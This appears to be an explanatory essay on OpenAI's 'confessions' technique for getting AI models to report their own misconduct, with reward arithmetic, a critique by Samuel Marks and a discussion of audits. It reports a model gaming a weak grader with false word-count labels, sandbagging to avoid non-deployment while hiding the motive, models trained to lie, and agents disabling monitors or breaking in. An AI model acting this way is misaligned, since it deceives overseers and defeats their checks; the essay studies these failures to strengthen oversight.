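OpenAI has tried to supply that reason with what it calls confessions. A confession is a second output in which an AI system states whether its first answer followed its instructions. OpenAI trains the confession only for honesty. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains how the training works.

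The model first does a task, such as writing a program, and a grader rewards it based on how good the result appears. The model must then write a confession listing what a good answer should have done, whether its own answer did each of those things, and any doubts or judgement calls. Another grader scores the confession only for honesty. The confession doesn't affect the first reward, so a model that cheated on the task keeps that reward and can earn another for admitting it cheated.

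Barak and colleagues compare this to an anonymous tip line on which the model can turn itself in. It is also an extreme form of leniency, since the model receives no penalty for what it admits.

The grader can still make mistakes, but honesty can pay even when it does. Let v be the chance that the grader accepts a true confession, and q the chance that a false one fools it. If both earn the same reward when they succeed, the model does better by telling the truth when

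v > q

If a programming task is so hard that a model has a 10% chance of solving it and a 50% chance of tricking the grader with a fake solution, the model gets more reward on average by cheating. If denying this also has a 50% chance of fooling the grader, but the grader accepts a true confession 90% of the time, the model gets more reward on average by cheating and then admitting it.

Barak and colleagues expect v to be high because admitting to cheating is much easier than solving the problem. The model can point to the line of code that tricks the test, and the grader only has to check that line instead of searching the whole program for faults. They also expect this to work best for the most blatant and deliberate misconduct, because the model can offer the clearest evidence of it.

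### The word-count experiment

OpenAI's researchers tested whether confessions would remain reliable with a poor grader by using the same weak model to grade both the answers and the confessions. The tasks specified how many words each sentence should have, and the grader was bad at counting.

The model being trained found a way to exploit the grader. In one example, the user asked for a letter from a chef with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whether or not the number was correct. As training went on, the grader became worse at noticing that answers broke the rule.

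The confessions, by contrast, became more accurate over the course of training, reaching nearly 100%, although the grader was no better at counting. In the chef example, the model admitted that it had labelled the sentences but hadn't met the word counts. Once the model confesses that the first sentence doesn't have 12 words, even a weak grader can check that sentence.

This is good evidence that an unreliable grader can still reward honest confessions when the misconduct is easy to point out. But miscounted words are an especially favourable case because anyone can recount them.

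### Confessions that leave out the motive

The results were weaker for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. In OpenAI's version, the instructions said that OpenAI would not deploy the model if it scored above 50%. A model that answers questions wrongly to stay below the limit should admit both the wrong answers and the reason for them.

After confession training, the share of sandbagging cases with a full admission appeared to fall. The researchers read the confessions and found that in most of the failures, the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say it was trying to stay under the limit. They treat these as borderline cases. For a regulator, though, the motive may be the most important part, because it separates a model that lacks a dangerous ability from one that is hiding it. The motive is also much harder to verify than the wrong answers, so the argument that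 true confessions are easy to check applies less to it.

Barak and colleagues also acknowledge that a model may answer honestly about what the confession form covers and leave out whatever nobody thought to ask about. Written reasoning has no fixed form, so it can reveal something unexpected. When they gave a monitor confessions instead of written reasoning, the monitor did worse in many cases, though some of the tests were about the influence of hints, which confessions weren't designed to reveal.

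The condition for honesty can also fail when misconduct is subtle. Suppose the grader has a 0.1% chance of noticing a clever manipulation, but a 5% chance of misunderstanding an honest explanation of it and marking the confession as inaccurate. The model then earns its reward more often by leaving the manipulation out (99.9% of the time) than by admitting it (95%).

A penalty for omissions could reverse this, but it would have to be very large. If a successful confession is worth 1 point and a misunderstood one is worth nothing, the model must lose more than 49 points whenever the grader catches it leaving something out. Barak has said that OpenAI is working on heavy penalties for omissions and on giving the grader more computing power than the model it grades. The extra computing power may be more useful, since it could make the grader more likely to notice a manipulation and less likely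 to misunderstand an honest account.

### Honesty or thoroughness

Samuel Marks, who leads a research group at Anthropic, agrees that models can learn to give more honest reports, but doubts that OpenAI's results show it. His group trained a model to answer truthfully when asked about its own earlier statements. They then tested it in five settings not used in training, three of which used models the researchers had taught to lie. The average rate of honest answers rose from 27% to 52%.

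Marks thinks this works only if the training includes situations in which the model would otherwise have lied. A model that already says elephants are larger than mice won't become more honest by practising that answer. His evidence comes partly from *Spilling the Beans* (2025), which trained models on 385 school-level questions. Each question appeared once with a correct answer and once with a false one, and the model learned to say truthfully whether the answer it had just given was correct. According to Marks, training the model only on the honest admissions, and not on the false answers before them, had almost no effect, because the model had admitted its errors every time even before training.

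His group also tried to create something like a confession, a marked section of the output that they trained only for honesty. They hoped the model would tell the truth there even if it lied in its main answer, but the model repeated the same lies. None of their attempts to make the section special worked better than training the model to be more honest in general and then asking for an honest answer.

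This challenges the idea behind confessions, which is that a model can learn to treat a separate output differently. But Marks expects the idea to work eventually, since models already seem to write things in their reasoning that they wouldn't put in an answer. OpenAI's training also differs from his group's, so a failure in one doesn't prove the other will fail.

Marks has doubts about OpenAI's own results because the model may not have been hiding anything before confession training, in which case the training can't have taught it to stop. When OpenAI's researchers examined the model's faulty confessions, they found no deliberate omissions. The faults seemed to come from confusion or ambiguity. Marks suspects that the training made the model more thorough, as a checklist helps an honest but careless employee.

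Barak accepted that the model confessed well without training and that the tests weren't designed to provoke dishonest confessions. His co-author Gabriel Wu thought Marks might be right about thoroughness, but didn't rule out an improvement in honesty. He pointed out that the model couldn't simply have learned to please the grader used in training, because the grader used in the tests had different instructions, which were to check whether the confession mentioned a particular kind of misconduct. He conceded that longer confessions might give the test grader more chances to say yes, and that on some tests the model also became slightly more likely to confess to things it hadn't done.

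Wu considered the word-count experiment the best reply, because there the model had learned to cheat and still learned to admit it. He also argued that trying harder to find the truth comes close to being more honest. Barak expected that without confession training, the accuracy of confessions in that experiment would have stayed flat, while Marks thought it might have improved anyway as the model learned to cheat. Nobody in the exchange had run that comparison. If Marks is right, confession training explains less of the rise to nearly 100%.

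Why a report is more thorough hardly matters to a developer looking for bugs, but it matters a great deal to a judge who relies on the report to rule out deliberate concealment. A method that reduces careless omissions, as a checklist does for employees, may do little to prevent deliberate ones.

### What a denial is worth

A denial is evidence of innocence only to the extent that a guilty model would have confessed. Let g be the chance of misconduct before the judge asks, and a the chance that a model which has misbehaved admits it. If innocent models never confess, the chance of misconduct after a denial is

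g × (1 − a) / (1 − g × a)

Suppose the judge starts with a 10% suspicion.

| Chance that a guilty model admits it | Suspicion after a denial |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 20% | 8.2% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

Opus 4.1 reported planted concepts about 20% of the time, and a denial from a system that unreliable should count as very weak evidence. A denial would be strong evidence if the model confessed to 99% of its misconduct and anyone could establish that rate for the kind of misconduct in question.

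An admission is more useful than a denial because it gives the judge something specific to check. If an agent reports that it switched off a monitor at 3 p.m., someone can check the monitor's records for that time. The admission might be false, as with Qwen's hands, but checking it takes an hour's work, while a false denial may never be discovered.

As with a developer's report, the judge can make a denial easier to test by asking for the underlying events. If an agent has to list every outside address it contacted, anyone with network logs can check the list. Asking several copies of the same model adds little because, as with peer prediction, they may all give the same false answer.

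### Misconduct that nobody planted

To measure how often models admit misconduct, researchers need cases in which they already know it occurred. They usually create these cases by tempting a model to cheat or training it to lie about a certain fact. A model that doesn't admit even this planted misconduct has clearly failed the test, but a pass is harder to interpret.

Researchers can only plant misconduct that they have thought of and can recognise, so planted cases will tend to be simpler than the ones they might miss. Suppose a model confesses to 95% of planted cases. Of its real misconduct, 60% resembles the planted cases, and it confesses to 95% of that. The other 40% is subtler, and it confesses to only 20% of it. Its true confession rate is then 65%. A judge who initially put the probability of misconduct at 10% and relied on the 95% figure would think a denial had lowered it to about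 0.6%, when the correct probability is 3.7%.

Checking the confessions against known incidents might not reveal the error. If the developer's monitors find only misconduct that resembles the planted cases, the model will appear to confess to 95% of real incidents too, because the check leaves out the undiscovered incidents that would lower the figure.

A model trained to lie about one fact may differ from a model that began to hide something during ordinary training. Researchers know what the planted lie is and roughly how the model learned it, and a method that works on that lie may depend on features that a lie learned in ordinary training lacks. A model that can tell it is being tested may also confess more readily than it would otherwise. When researchers save effort by writing the misconduct into a transcript themselves, the model is reporting on something it didn't do. Barak and colleagues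 say they don't yet know whether models confess more accurately to their own conduct than to another model's.

A developer could randomly select ordinary runs in which the model reported nothing wrong and have investigators check the logs. The Danish tax authority used random audits in this way to learn how much income people hide. Unlike planting misconduct, this method doesn't require guessing in advance what the misconduct will look like. If investigators checked 500 such runs and found nothing, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.6% of all runs in which the model reported nothing wrong involved misconduct visible in the logs.

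That would be reassuring about common faults, but not about rare and serious ones. Anthropic found three break-ins in about 141,000 runs. At that rate, a random sample of 500 runs would have about a 1% chance of including at least one. Investigators would need to examine roughly 141,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. They could examine fewer by sampling mainly from runs where an agent used a network, but they would then be more likely to miss misconduct that doesn't need one.
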